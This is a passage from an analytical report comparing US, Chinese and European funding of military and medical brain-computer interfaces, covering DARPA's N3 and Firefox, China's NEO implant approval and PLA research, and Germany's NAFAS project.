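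N3 addressed the same problem. DARPA's *Nonsurgical Neural Interfaces Could Significantly Expand Use of Neurotechnology* (2018) launched the programme, and the agency chose six teams in May 2019. Al Emondi, the programme manager, argued that drones, AI and cyber operations might make future conflicts too fast for people to manage with existing tools, and that a direct link to the brain would keep commanders "meaningfully involved". His argument assumes that reading screens and working controls by hand cause much of the delay, but neither N3's specification nor its planned tests would have established this.

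DARPA's programme page, *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, sets the target as a portable device that can read from and write to 16 independent channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue in 50 milliseconds. A channel is a spot that the device can record or stimulate separately from its neighbours. Each would cover one cubic millimetre, which still holds thousands of neurons, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*. The device would therefore have been much coarser than an electrode that records a single cell.

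It would still have been a big advance on existing wearable sensors, because EEG is too coarse to meet that target and fNIRS is too slow. Neither can write to the brain, and stimulators outside the head typically affect a much larger volume than one cubic millimetre.

The teams used light, sound, electricity and magnetism in different combinations.

| Team | How it would read | How it would write | What enters the body |
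|---|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Nanoparticles convert neurons' electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles convert magnetic signals into electrical ones | Injected nanoparticles |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Light, which ultrasound guides into and out of the brain | Electric fields that interfere with each other | Nothing |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Laser light that detects tiny changes in the tissue | A two-way device was the goal, but DARPA described only reading | Nothing |
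| PARC | No reading method | Ultrasound combined with magnetic fields | Nothing |
| Rice University | Light scattered by brain tissue | Magnetic fields acting on modified neurons | Genetic material |
| Teledyne | Small sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields | Focused ultrasound | Nothing |

Energy strong enough to affect a deep target usually affects everything on the way to it, and the writing methods try to avoid this. PARC's method combined ultrasound with a magnetic field. Ultrasound makes tissue vibrate at its focus, and charged particles moving through a magnetic field produce a current, so the current should be concentrated at the focus. Carnegie Mellon University's team planned to use the fact that neurons' response to an electric field is not proportional to its strength, so a suitable combination of fields could activate some cells and leave others alone. The university's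 *Wearable system to sense and stimulate the brain* describes a flexible patch of stimulators whose pattern of currents would compensate for the blurring caused by the scalp and skull.

DARPA called the Battelle and Rice designs "minutely invasive" because they needed no incision, but the term covered some serious interventions. Rice planned to use a virus to carry instructions into neurons for making new proteins, so that the cells would signal when they were active. A soldier could take off the headset after a mission, as Emondi imagined, but could not undo the genetic change. Battelle's particles would not have altered anyone's genes, though someone would still have had to show that they were safe in the brain.

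### What N3 produced

DARPA's N3 programme had three phases over four years. Teams had one year to show that they could read from and write to brain tissue through the skull, then 18 months to build working devices and test them on live animals. Those that succeeded would then test their devices on people. DARPA's page now lists N3 as complete but contains no results, so "complete" may mean only that the work has ended.

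Rice's team produced one of the clearest results. *Wireless activation of targeted brain circuits in less than one second* (Medical Xpress, 2022) reports that the researchers used magnetic fields to activate chosen neural circuits in freely moving flies in less than a second. They could control more than one circuit, which is a step towards separate channels. Jacob Robinson, who led the team, wanted to cut the response time to "a few hundredths of a second" and acknowledged that there was some way to go. N3's limit was 50 milliseconds, or five hundredths of a second, for both reading and writing. Flies' brains are also far smaller than ours and have no thick skull around them.

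Battelle got as far as the second phase. It announced that its team had met several of N3's targets in the first phase, including "precise reading and writing to neurons". The second phase concentrated on writing to neurons. The team planned to inject the particles, draw them to the right part of the brain with a magnet and control them from an external device. Battelle would have worked with regulators to prepare for human trials if DARPA had selected it for the third phase.

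Later research helps explain why this approach is difficult. Nanowerk (2026) reported that several groups had used magnetoelectric particles to activate neurons in cell cultures and rodents, but with unpredictable results. One batch could make neurons fire while a nearly identical batch had hardly any effect, and researchers had no theory to explain the difference. A military device would need the particles to behave the same way in every user.

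Johns Hopkins APL made progress on reading brain activity. *A New Path to Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface* reports that brain tissue changes shape by tens of nanometres when neurons fire, and that the laboratory's laser system could detect the movement. The study addressed only the first of two challenges that David Blodgett, who led the project, described: finding a signal that shows when and where neurons are active, and recording it through the scalp and skull.

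No N3 team has publicly shown a device that reads from and writes to 16 channels in a person, or one that meets the whole specification in an animal. The results support narrower claims, for example that magnetic fields can switch on selected circuits in modified flies. These results are reasonable for a programme designed to try risky ideas, but they give little support to forecasts that soldiers will soon control drone swarms with a headset.

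### How Firefox would read the brain with light

DARPA's next attempt builds on the kind of signal APL found. In August 2026 the agency announced Firefox, a planned 36-month programme to record neurons through the skull by detecting their movement.

The method is called coherent optical sensing. A laser beam splits in two. One half enters the head, scatters off the tissue and comes back, while the other follows a path of known length. When the halves meet again they interfere, brightening where their waves line up and dimming where they do not. If the tissue moves, the returning light travels a slightly different distance and the interference changes. In the simplest case, with the tissue moving directly along the beam, the shift is

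Δφ = 4πnd / λ

Here d is the distance the tissue moves, λ is the wavelength of the light and n is the tissue's refractive index, about 1.4. The formula contains 4π rather than 2π because the light covers the distance twice, on the way in and on the way out. Firefox would use light with a wavelength of 1,310 nanometres, so a movement of 10 nanometres would shift the wave by about 0.13 radians, or roughly 2% of a cycle. Repeated measurements show how fast the tissue is moving.

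The system also has to filter out light that bounced off the scalp and skull. Firefox would use a laser with a short coherence length, so the two halves of the beam interfere only if they have travelled almost the same distance. Engineers can select light from a particular depth by adjusting the length of the reference path. Scattering removes most of the light on the way, and some of what remains has taken a winding route.

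A bigger difficulty is that the brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath. RoaFiore, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Free Functional Imaging of Vagus Nerve Stimulation-Evoked Potentials at the Cortical Surface*, show how much effort it takes to isolate the movement caused by neural activity. They used APL's system on 17 anaesthetised rats, each with a five-millimetre opening in its skull. They placed the rats on a floating table and chose stimulation rates that would not coincide with the heartbeat. They also paralysed eight of the rats and stopped their ventilators for up to ten seconds while recording.

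The rats' brains responded about five milliseconds after each pulse to the vagus nerve, and stronger pulses produced larger movements. In some animals the researchers also recorded electrical activity at the same time to check that the optical signal was real. But they averaged the responses to 50 pulses for each measurement, which takes more than three seconds at the 13 to 15 pulses a second used in most tests. Averaging also requires knowing exactly when each response began, whereas a soldier's spontaneous intention to turn a drone would come once, at an unknown moment.

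### What DARPA says it has recorded in people

DARPA says it has already measured neural activity in humans, not only in exposed rat brains. According to its *Firefox Proposers Day* (2026), an earlier project used a fibre placed on the scalp to measure the movement of "a small population of neurons firing in the human cortex". Its *Proposer Day* (2026) describes a system "capable of recording neural signals at cortical depth in humans".

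If that is right, someone has solved the problem that Blodgett's team left open, at least at one point in the brain. The animal work makes the claim plausible, but outsiders cannot yet judge it because neither announcement includes data, the number of volunteers, what the volunteers were doing or how many repetitions the researchers averaged. The announcements also lack an explanation of how DARPA's contractors ruled out pulse and muscle movement.

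Even by DARPA's account, the system is far from a usable interface. The agency's programme page says that current models have only one sensor channel and produce more data than conventional digital computers can comfortably handle. In the rat experiment, for example, the camera recorded 64 by 64 points 4,000 times a second, or about 16 million readings a second from a patch four millimetres wide.

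Under Firefox, some teams would build scanners that steer the beam across a volume of tissue. Others would build analogue processors, possibly optical ones, to extract the useful signal so that a computer does not have to digitise everything. A separate contractor would combine the parts and test them. DARPA does not expect the development teams to experiment on animals or people, and it treats knowledge of neuroscience as optional.

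DARPA's original notice (2026) set a long-term goal of 100 channels, with a resolution of 50 microns in space and 100 microseconds in time. A cube of cortex 50 microns across contains only a few neurons and has one eight-thousandth the volume of an N3 channel. A nerve impulse lasts about a millisecond, so the system could take around ten readings during each one. An amended notice dropped these numbers and referred to a "high-channel" interface with single-neuron resolution. DARPA may have moved the figures to its formal request for proposals, but without them the public cannot tell what would count as success.

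Firefox is also less ambitious than N3 in one respect, because its notices cover only reading a soldier's brain activity, not sending information or commands into the brain.

The programme is not secret; DARPA opened the proposers' day to as many as 160 people and banned classified material from the posters. Published accounts give different dates for the event because DARPA first scheduled it for 1 September and then moved it to 21 September, the date on its own page. The Sociable's *DARPA ‘Firefox’ to advance brain-computer interface speed, scale & performance* (2026) mostly repeats the public notices. It adds a social media user's remark about the 1982 film *Firefox*, in which a pilot fires missiles by thought, but the remark is not evidence of what DARPA plans to build.

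By early December 2026 DARPA had not announced any Firefox awards. If contracts begin in 2027, the three years of work would finish in 2030, and turning the result into equipment would take longer.

Pedro Irazoqui, the manager of Firefox, was the senior researcher on the rat study and joined DARPA in January 2024. His experience should help him run a difficult optics programme. It also makes independent testing more important, because he helped develop the approach that the testers will assess.

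DARPA is still funding ways to change brain activity. The Sociable describes AWARE, which would keep sleep-deprived people alert by using near-infrared light to switch drugs on and off in the body, and SHINE, which seeks to repair faulty brain circuits. Another programme, Bridging the Gap Plus, aims to restore movement, breathing and touch after spinal injury. These projects have different aims, and success in one would not show that DARPA was close to a thought-controlled weapon.

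### The civilian research that defence relies on

Much of the underlying science comes from the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme that President Obama launched in 2013 to develop tools for studying the brain. DARPA was one of its founding agencies, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) provides most of the money. NSCEB calls the initiative the main source of government funding for neurobiology and reports that its NIH budget has fallen by about half in three years. The initiative's legal authorisation expires in 2027.

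NIH's budget for the BRAIN Initiative fell from $680 million in fiscal 2023 to $321 million in fiscal 2025. Part of that money came from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law in which Congress set a separate sum for each year. The Cures Act contribution fell from $450 million to $91 million over the same period, which accounts for the whole decline. Congress could have made up the difference from the regular budget but did not.

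The cuts will probably affect future military devices more than current ones. DARPA's programmes tend to last three to five years and start from a scientific finding that someone else has made. If fewer laboratories study how neurons behave, DARPA will have fewer findings to build on, though the effect may take years to appear.

NSCEB also warns that China is becoming the leader in the field. It complains that at least six US federal bodies fund or regulate parts of the field without shared milestones, and it wants a national office to coordinate them. Coordination might reduce duplication, but N3 benefited from having six teams try different physical methods at once, and a single plan could discourage that.

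Coordination alone would not get products to patients. NSCEB notes that no implantable BCI is commercially available in the United States and that Medicare, the public health insurer for older and disabled people, does not currently cover one. It also puts the chance that a new neurological treatment will go from first trials to approval at 5.9%, but it cites a report on drug development for that figure, which is weak evidence about devices.

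### From defence contracts to companies

Some DARPA-funded research has reached patients through private firms. Paradromics, the company in NESD, later developed a speech implant and announced in November 2025 that US regulators had approved a clinical trial. DARPA also helped pay for early animal research on the stent that Synchron, another implant company, places in a vein in the brain. Both companies have since raised private capital to develop medical products.

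IQT (formerly In-Q-Tel), a non-profit that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, joined a $200 million funding round for Synchron in November 2025. The investment shows that someone close to those agencies considers the technology worth following, but it doesn't establish that an agency intends to use Synchron's stent, which requires surgery and was designed for people with paralysis.

Military funding can also go to companies that already sell to consumers. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports a $1.2 million Air Force project with Neurable, which makes headphones with built-in electrodes. The contract is very small by defence standards, but Neurable has already paid for much of the product's development, so the armed forces may get more for their money than they would from a new laboratory programme.

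### What public budgets cannot show

No one can add these figures up to get total US military spending on neurotechnology. DARPA declined to give IEEE Spectrum the total for N3, although two teams disclosed grants of $19.48 million and $18 million. If all six teams' grants had been about that size, the programme would have cost around $112 million. But those amounts may have covered all three phases, and a team that dropped out early would probably have received less.

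Some money may also be counted twice. Mukherjee describes NESD as part of DARPA's support for the BRAIN Initiative, so its $65 million could appear in both military and civilian totals. Other spending may be missed, because service laboratories fund their own research and a contract for "human performance" may include a brain sensor without mentioning it in the title. Conversely, a DARPA grant may fund a treatment for spinal injuries that has no use in combat.

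Budgets also do not show what the government has learned. A cheap experiment that showed a method could not work might be more useful than an expensive prototype, but DARPA's page on N3 does not report which approaches failed or why. Classified spending is even harder to assess. The government publishes totals for its intelligence budget without listing individual projects, so a secret neurotechnology programme could exist without appearing in the public accounts.

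## What is China funding, and how much of it is military?

China's government publishes detailed targets for BCIs but says little about what it spends on them. Most of the work it publicly describes is medical or commercial. Military universities and hospitals also do BCI research and publish some of it in open journals. Outsiders have to estimate their share from indirect evidence such as authors' affiliations.

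### Plans, targets and public money

China launched the China Brain Project, its national brain research program, in 2016 and intends to run it until 2030. Officials describe it as one body with two wings. The body is basic research into how the brain produces thought, and the wings are brain-inspired computing, including AI, and the treatment of brain disorders. The Ministry of Science and Technology did not issue its first major call for proposals until 2021. The call offered about 3.1 billion yuan (nearly $500 million) for projects lasting several years, which was less than NIH's budget for the US BRAIN Initiative in fiscal 2023 alone.

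China's main BCI policy is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry* (2025). Its goals for 2027 include electrodes, chips and complete devices at "internationally advanced levels", wider use in factories, health care and consumer goods, and two or three industrial clusters. By 2030, China is meant to have two or three globally influential BCI companies and rank among the leading countries. The ministries issued the document in July 2025, but Xinhua's *China aims to achieve breakthroughs in brain-computer interface technology by 2027* (2025) appeared on 7 August, so accounts differ on the month.

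Six other bodies signed the policy: the economic planning agency, the education ministry, the health commission, the medical products regulator, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC). None is military, but SASAC oversees China's large state-owned arms makers, and the ministries addressed the document to "relevant central enterprises", the category those companies belong to. Arms makers may therefore take part, though the stated goals are industrial and medical.

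The government called BCIs a "future industry" in its 2026 work report, and the outline of the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 includes them, according to Xinhua's *China's brain-computer interface sector achieves accelerating progress* (2026). Xinhua gives no figure for national spending, but some local sums are public. Under the Huangpu District Science and Technology Commission's *Several Measures to Promote Brain-Computer Interface Innovation and Translation Services* (2025), the Shanghai district will match a company's national or city grant with up to 2 million yuan, a little under $300,000. It will also pay up to 30% of the cost of a research project on sensors, chips or software, to the same maximum.

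Local targets can be extremely ambitious. Sichuan province plans 3,000 implant operations a year by 2030, according to *Brain-Computer Interface Industry Set for Explosive Growth*, from the state-owned news site Huanqiu. Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants* reported that in late 2026 only about 120 people in China had lived with a BCI implant for more than a month. Sichuan's annual target is 25 times that number, so it is better evidence of official enthusiasm than of likely demand.

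### Who does the work

Most of the Chinese market is for devices worn outside the head. China Briefing's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Industry* puts the whole market at 3.2 billion yuan in 2024, about 82% of it non-invasive. The figures come from CCID, a consultancy under the industry ministry that led the BCI policy. The best-known company in the non-invasive market is BrainCo, which Chinese students founded at Harvard's Innovation Lab. It sells bionic hands and attention-monitoring headbands.

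Several Chinese companies make brain implants. Neuracle came out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University. NeuroXess and StairMed, both in Shanghai, have founders who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and previously worked or studied in the United States. In Beijing, the Chinese Institute for Brain Research and the company NeuCyber developed Beinao-1, which places electrodes on the outside of the dura. Xinhua reports that Beinao-1's clinical trial began in March 2026.

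The most detailed survey of the field is *Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and King's College London. Tianjin University had the most papers in the survey, with 95, followed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 55 and Tsinghua with 52. The survey also cites a Chinese ministry report that counted more than 100 brain-computer interface companies in 2023, about twice as many as two years earlier.

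### The first implant on sale

On 13 March 2026 China's medical products regulator approved NEO, Neuracle's implant for people with spinal cord injuries. It is about the size of a coin and sits between the skull and the dura, where eight electrode contacts pick up signals from the motor cortex. When the user tries to grasp something, a decoder detects the attempt and an air-powered glove closes the hand.

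The approval covers only adults aged 18 to 60 who have injured the spinal cord in the neck and can still move their upper arms somewhat but can't grasp properly. Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) describes a trial of 32 cases in which the university's Huashan Hospital worked with 11 other institutions. Four earlier feasibility cases bring the total to 36 operations. *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S.*, by the American implant company Paradromics, reports that every patient could use the glove at home and that the device caused no serious harm. However, *Brain-computer interfaces in China* (Kovalev, 2026), a blog post by a researcher in Spain, lists only a preprint about one patient as NEO's published data.

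Huashan Hospital performed the first commercial operation on 13 July on a patient whose hand function had been impaired by a car accident ten years earlier, according to China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). Paradromics puts the total cost at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan and says public insurance does not yet cover it. But officials had created billing categories for BCIs a year before a product was available, so coverage could follow fairly quickly.

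*China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that another implant, from NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July. China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026) describes a plan to start a nationwide hospital pilot of the country's "flagship" system by 2027.

Chinese hospitals can also start some human studies of implants without the regulator's advance approval. Kovalev explains that the hospital reviews the laboratory and animal tests. Since May 2026, the hospital has only had to notify the National Health Commission, which can stop the study later. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews this evidence before a study begins. China's approach gets devices into patients sooner, but it relies on hospitals to judge projects in which they may have a stake.

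### PLA laboratories and authors

The best public evidence of a military link is research by People's Liberation Army (PLA) institutions. In November 2026 the PLA's Air Force Medical University hosted an aviation medicine conference in Xi'an, where BCIs and neuromodulation for aircrew were a main topic. Global Times' *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026) reports that Yang Liu of the university described using weak electrical currents through the skull to relieve pilots' mental fatigue between missions.

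This is good evidence that the PLA is interested, because its university organised the event and state media publicised it. It is much weaker evidence that the methods work, because the article doesn't give the number of pilots or any measured effect. The article also presents an attention-training system as part of a display of "cognitive computing and non-invasive BCI", but the system uses eye-tracking and unspecified physiological data, and may not record brain activity.

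The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), another PLA institution, publishes openly on BCIs. Hannas and colleagues found 24 papers with a first author from NUDT. Hu Dewen, one of its most frequent authors, joined the PLA in 1986 and won a national BCI prize in 2023. Yin Erwei, whose papers list an address at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, also won that year. Military researchers are therefore part of mainstream Chinese BCI science.

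A PLA connection can also be medical. The PLA's 301 Hospital supported work at Nankai University on electrodes that reach the motor cortex through a blood vessel, the same general approach as Synchron's stent. The hospital treats civilians as well as soldiers, so its involvement does not show that the electrodes have a military purpose.

### What the CSET study can and cannot measure

Hannas and colleagues wanted to find research that might improve healthy people's abilities rather than restore lost ones. They searched for papers on BCIs from 2020 to 2022 and found 1,562 with a Chinese affiliation. Two neuroscientists judged each paper separately and agreed on only 106. The team added 35 papers from other searches, then looked for more by following co-authors and references. After further checks, they had 663 papers, some from 2023. A similar review reduced 346 patents to 114.

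This was a reasonable way to map the field, but its coverage is incomplete. Following co-authors tends to turn up large, well-connected groups, which may have inflated the counts for universities like Tianjin. The study also excludes military applications, on the grounds that other specialists study them and that readers can infer military uses from general progress, so it cannot show how much Chinese BCI research is military.

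Its list of affiliations allows a rough estimate of the military share, which depends heavily on which institutions count as military. The table uses the first author's affiliation. It starts with the PLA's own university and adds institutions with progressively weaker military ties.

| Institutions counted as military | Papers | Share of 663 |
|---|---|---|
| NUDT, which belongs to the PLA | 24 | 3.6% |
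| Plus Beijing Institute of Technology, a civilian university with close ties to arms makers | 49 | 7.4% |
| Plus Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has joint research facilities with the PLA | 104 | 15.7% |
| Plus Zhejiang and Huazhong universities, affiliated with a laboratory that has NUDT on its oversight board | 128 | 19.3% |

The first row probably understates PLA research because it omits other PLA institutions and any classified work. The last row counts a great deal of ordinary university science as military because of an institutional tie. None of these percentages measures spending, since a paper on electrode materials may cost far more than one that analyses an existing EEG dataset.

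Most of the papers used EEG, and surprisingly many tried to detect emotions. Max Riesenhuber, one of the two neuroscientists, judged that EEG could already extract information about attention, fatigue and even deception from healthy people. He based this on how much data the sensors deliver, which does not show that a decoder's output is accurate. He was less impressed by attempts to fly drones with non-invasive BCIs, calling them "gimmicks" because hand controls perform much better.

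### Patents, tenders and official policy

Patents provide little evidence of military involvement. The eight institutions with three or more patents in the CSET collection are all civilian universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But China keeps classified defence patents out of public databases, so the PLA may hold patents that don't appear in the collection.

Procurement notices and contest rules would be more useful, because the PLA uses them to specify what it wants and sometimes what it will pay. A series of tenders for EEG helmets, for example, would be stronger evidence of military demand than many more university papers. The PLA posts some unclassified notices online, but neither Hannas and colleagues nor NSCEB describes a PLA tender, contest or contract for a BCI.

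Analysts often rely instead on military-civil fusion, China's national policy of sharing technology, facilities and expertise between civilian and military organisations. The policy makes it easier for the PLA to obtain a useful civilian decoder, but it does not prove that the PLA has obtained one or that a particular university designed its research for soldiers. Paradromics and Synchron would count as military companies by the same reasoning, because DARPA helped fund the early research behind both.

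The weakest evidence comes from general statements about enhancement. Hannas and colleagues write that Chinese guidelines from February 2024 stated cognitive enhancement "unambiguously" as a goal. The passages they cite list "augmentative" BCIs as one of five types of research and define the term, which falls short of making enhancement a national aim. The company NeuraMatrix says openly that it wants to increase people's cognitive power by merging human and artificial intelligence, but this claim may be meant to attract investors.

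NSCEB's paper has a similar gap. It warns that countries could use BCIs to control drone swarms "at the speed of thought", but its two references for this are a 2019 magazine article about American military research and a blog post on the laws of war. Neither is evidence of a Chinese programme. PLA writers do discuss the mind as a domain of conflict, and the US government has accused Chinese military medical institutes of working on "brain-control weaponry", but neither the writing nor the accusation shows how much China spends on BCIs.

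### Is China becoming the global leader?

NSCEB claims that China is "emerging as the new global leader in BCIs". Its paper bases this mainly on the NEO approval, China's national strategy and the decline in US research funding, and does not compare the two countries' patients, papers or electrode counts. NSCEB's chair, Senator Todd Young, is quoted in *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (Bettelheim, 2026) as saying that China is moving such technologies "faster than the United States can".

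The United States has since moved towards an approval of its own. In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, which the company calls the country's first pivotal trial of an implantable BCI. A pivotal trial is meant to produce the evidence a regulator needs for approval. Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental and that even a successful trial would not guarantee permission to sell it.

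| Measure | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for long-term use | NEO, March 2026 | None | Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* |
| Trials | 32-case NEO trial complete; Beinao-1 enrolling | Neuralink's LINK cleared to start; earlier-stage trials at Synchron and Paradromics | Fudan University, Xinhua, Silverman, Paradromics |
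| People with implants | About 120 for more than a month | More than 30 with Neuralink's device; no matching national total | Yicai Global, Silverman |
| Electrodes or channels | 8 in NEO; 256 in NeuroXess's device; 1,000 in a system BCIFlex has unveiled | 16 in Synchron's stent; 256 in a BrainGate speech implant; 1,024 in Precision Neuroscience's sheet | Kovalev, Xinhua, Paradromics |
| Papers | 663 on possible enhancement, 2020–2023 | No count by the same method | Hannas and colleagues |
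| Private investment in 2026 | About $1.08 billion, January to June | $932 million, January to mid-November | Kovalev |

China leads in approvals, but that lead depends on definitions. Its NEO implant is the first approved for long-term use that turns an intended movement into a command. US regulators had already approved NeuroPace's epilepsy implant, which records brain activity and stimulates the brain when it detects signs of a seizure. Paradromics classes that device as neuromodulation because it does not decode what the user intends to do. In April 2025 the FDA also cleared Precision Neuroscience's electrode sheet, but only for up to 30 days in the body.

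China probably also has more people living with BCI implants. The comparison is rough because Yicai's total of 120 may include very different kinds of devices, and NEO's trials account for only 36. A rise in the total could also reflect China's looser rules for hospital studies more than better technology. NSCEB says many implants fail within a year, so the number still working after two years would be a better measure.

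The United States is ahead on performance. NEO helps people close a hand, whereas the speech implant that Card and colleagues tested lets a man communicate at 56 words a minute. Paradromics similarly argues that sensors above the dura can't provide the detail needed to control a full robotic arm. Its account has errors, such as saying NEO has eight contacts in one passage and up to 256 channels in another. Electrode counts are a poor guide to what a device can do. The Chinese company Neuracom, also known as Zhonghua, claims 65,536 channels, but Kovalev found no paper to support the claim.

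The evidence on research is less clear. The CSET study's reviewers judged China's non-invasive work comparable to that of other advanced countries and its implants to be "approaching global standards". This was expert opinion, because the study did not select American papers in the same way for comparison. About 84% of the papers came from Chinese institutions alone, and the share with foreign co-authors was falling. This suggests that restricting collaboration would do little to slow Chinese research, although co-authorship does not measure what founders and professors learned while training abroad.

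Kovalev's figures, which come from two different compilers, suggest that Chinese companies raised more private investment in six months of 2026 than American start-ups did in ten and a half months. The Chinese total was three times the roughly $360 million those companies raised in all of 2025, when Neuralink alone raised $650 million in a single round. Any Chinese lead is therefore less than a year old, and one large American deal could erase it.

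NSCEB's claim is therefore strongest for deployment. China has coordinated approval, pricing and hospital trials, and NSCEB adds that China has historically been the main source of monkeys for BCI research, which are now scarce in the United States. The claim is premature for technical performance. Paradromics disputes that China leads technically, but it asks for much the same remedies as NSCEB, namely faster approval and Medicare payment. The company would profit from both, so it has reason to praise American technology while warning about Chinese policy.

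A lead in medical implants would also be weak evidence of military strength, because healthy soldiers are unlikely to receive them. The PLA would benefit more from progress in wearable sensors, where the CSET reviewers described rough parity.

### An earlier forecast

In *Neurotechnology and International Security* (2023), Margaret Kosal and Joy Putney tried to predict which country would adopt BCIs first. They compared the conditions for commercial and military adoption and concluded that China was likely to adopt them earlier, even though it had started its brain project later and with less money. Kosal later served as an outside reviewer of the CSET study, so the two works are not entirely independent.

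The commercial forecast has been fairly accurate. China approved an implant first, and the United States still has none on general sale. But NEO has been available for only a few months, to a small group of patients who would mostly have to pay for it themselves. Wearable BCIs, which are much more common, have been on sale in both countries for years.

The military forecast remains untested. The PLA has shown interest in BCIs for pilots, and the US Air Force has paid for work on Neurable's headphones, but neither has announced that a BCI is in regular service.

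## Who pays for military neurotechnology in Europe?

A German agency, the European Union and a few defence ministries pay for separate military neurotechnology projects in Europe, while NATO mostly brings national researchers together. No European agency runs large neurotechnology programmes for the armed forces, as DARPA does in the United States. *Action Potentials* (Hensing and Schlecht, 2025), a report for the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, describes European investment in military neurotechnology research as "very limited".

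Some of the spending is also easy to miss. Germany's main award came from a cybersecurity agency, and the EU's came from a project on fighter cockpits. Neither budget has a line for brain-computer interfaces, so adding up programmes with "neuro" in the title would not give a European total.

### Germany's award to Zander Laboratories

On 15 December 2023 the Cyberagentur, Germany's agency for innovation in cybersecurity, signed a contract worth about €30 million with Zander Laboratories, a start-up with offices in Cottbus and Delft. The money is not purely military, because the defence and interior ministries jointly oversee the agency, which the German federal government owns. *Tech to transform human-machine interaction with brain data wins €30M* (The Next Web, 2023) reports that the project will target uses in "internal and external security", which could include police work as well as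 defence.

Cyberagentur opened the competition in October 2022 and chose Zander Labs over four other bidders (Cyberagentur, 2023). The project, Neuroadaptivity for Autonomous Systems (NAFAS), has a budget of €29.85 million over 48 months, according to Cyberagentur's *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCI)*. That was about $33 million at the time, considerably more than either of the two N3 grants that DARPA's contractors disclosed. It was an unusually large sum to commit to one company, although Germany has spent far less than the United States overall.

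Fraunhofer IDMT's *NAFAS*, from a German research institute that is a partner in the project, calls the project the largest single-financed research project in the EU. This can be true only in a narrow sense, such as one national agency paying one contractor. The EU had already committed €75 million to the cockpit project and more than €400 million to the Human Brain Project, a civilian brain-mapping and modelling effort that ended in 2023.

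Thorsten Zander, who runs the company, told The Next Web that the United States prefers invasive BCIs while Europe has opted for non-invasive ones. This fits American companies such as Neuralink but not the American military, since DARPA had launched N3 five years earlier to develop interfaces that don't require surgery.

### How NAFAS would let a machine adapt to its user

Zander Labs is building an EEG-based passive BCI, which would let a machine respond to the operator's mental state rather than to commands. For example, software that helps one person supervise several drones could hold back minor alerts when the decoder detects a heavy workload. The design depends on how reliably decoders can detect workload.

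The project's second aim is to let AI learn directly from the brain. When a machine does something unexpected, the brain of a person watching it responds within a fraction of a second. A decoder can turn that response into a rough score for the machine's last action. The machine can then favour actions that score well, so the operator trains it just by watching.

Zander and colleagues demonstrated a simple version in 2016. Volunteers watched a cursor move around a grid while a decoder used their EEG to estimate how far each move departed from what they expected. The computer used those estimates to work out where the cursor should go and steered it there without any deliberate command from them.

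NAFAS is much more ambitious and, according to The Next Web, would transfer a user's "knowledge, goals, and values" to the machine. A cursor on a grid has only a few possible moves, so a signal that means "unexpected" quickly narrows down the right one. A drone might change course, speed and target within a second, and the same signal would not show which change surprised the operator. It also would not show whether the surprise was unwelcome, since an operator can be surprised when the machine is right. The 2016 experiment therefore supports the idea of using brain responses as feedback, but gives little reason to expect that a machine could learn someone's values from them.

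Privacy is another difficulty, because a passive BCI collects information that its user has not chosen to send. Before awarding the contract, the Cyberagentur commissioned a study that produced a "Brain Privacy Framework", which analyzes the security risks and ways to avoid them through design. The prototype is supposed to give users full control over their data. This would be harder to guarantee for soldiers than for consumers, because soldiers' superiors might order them to keep the headset on.

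### What the project has delivered

Three years into a four-year contract, the most visible product is hardware. Zander Labs' *Mobile EEG suite* describes electrodes that users can put on themselves, miniature amplifiers and a dedicated BCI processor for long use in everyday settings. Fraunhofer IDMT's 2026 announcement, *Mobile EEG for neuroadaptive systems*, also presents the portable EEG equipment. This progress is useful because laboratory EEG often needs conductive gel and an assistant to fit the cap. However, better electrodes are not evidence that the decoder works, and the company's description gives no accuracy figures.

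The contract also calls for four demonstrators, which the Cyberagentur plans to test in safety-critical applications. The agency still describes them as a future result and lists the programme as in its "project phase". If the work stays on schedule, it will finish around the end of 2027. The demonstrators will be a much better test than the hardware, particularly if the agency publishes how they compare with the same systems without brain data.

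### What the European Defence Fund pays for

The European Defence Fund (EDF) supports joint military research and development by EU countries and Norway. Its clearest link to neurotechnology is EPIIC, a fighter cockpit project led by the French company Thales. The European Commission's *Enhanced Pilot Interfaces & Interactions for fighter Cockpit* (2023) puts the EU's contribution at up to €75 million of the 37-month project's €77.8 million cost.

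Most of that money funds work unrelated to the brain. ASDNews' *Thales Takes the Lead in the European EPIIC Research Project* (2023), which reproduces the company's announcement, lists 27 participants from 12 countries working on helmet sights, curved screens, images projected onto the canopy and a virtual assistant. Thales is also developing a Crew Monitoring System that could detect fatigue, stress or a lack of oxygen. The helmet would be "able to house" sensors for blood oxygen, heart rate and brain activity, and the assistant could take the pilot's condition into account.

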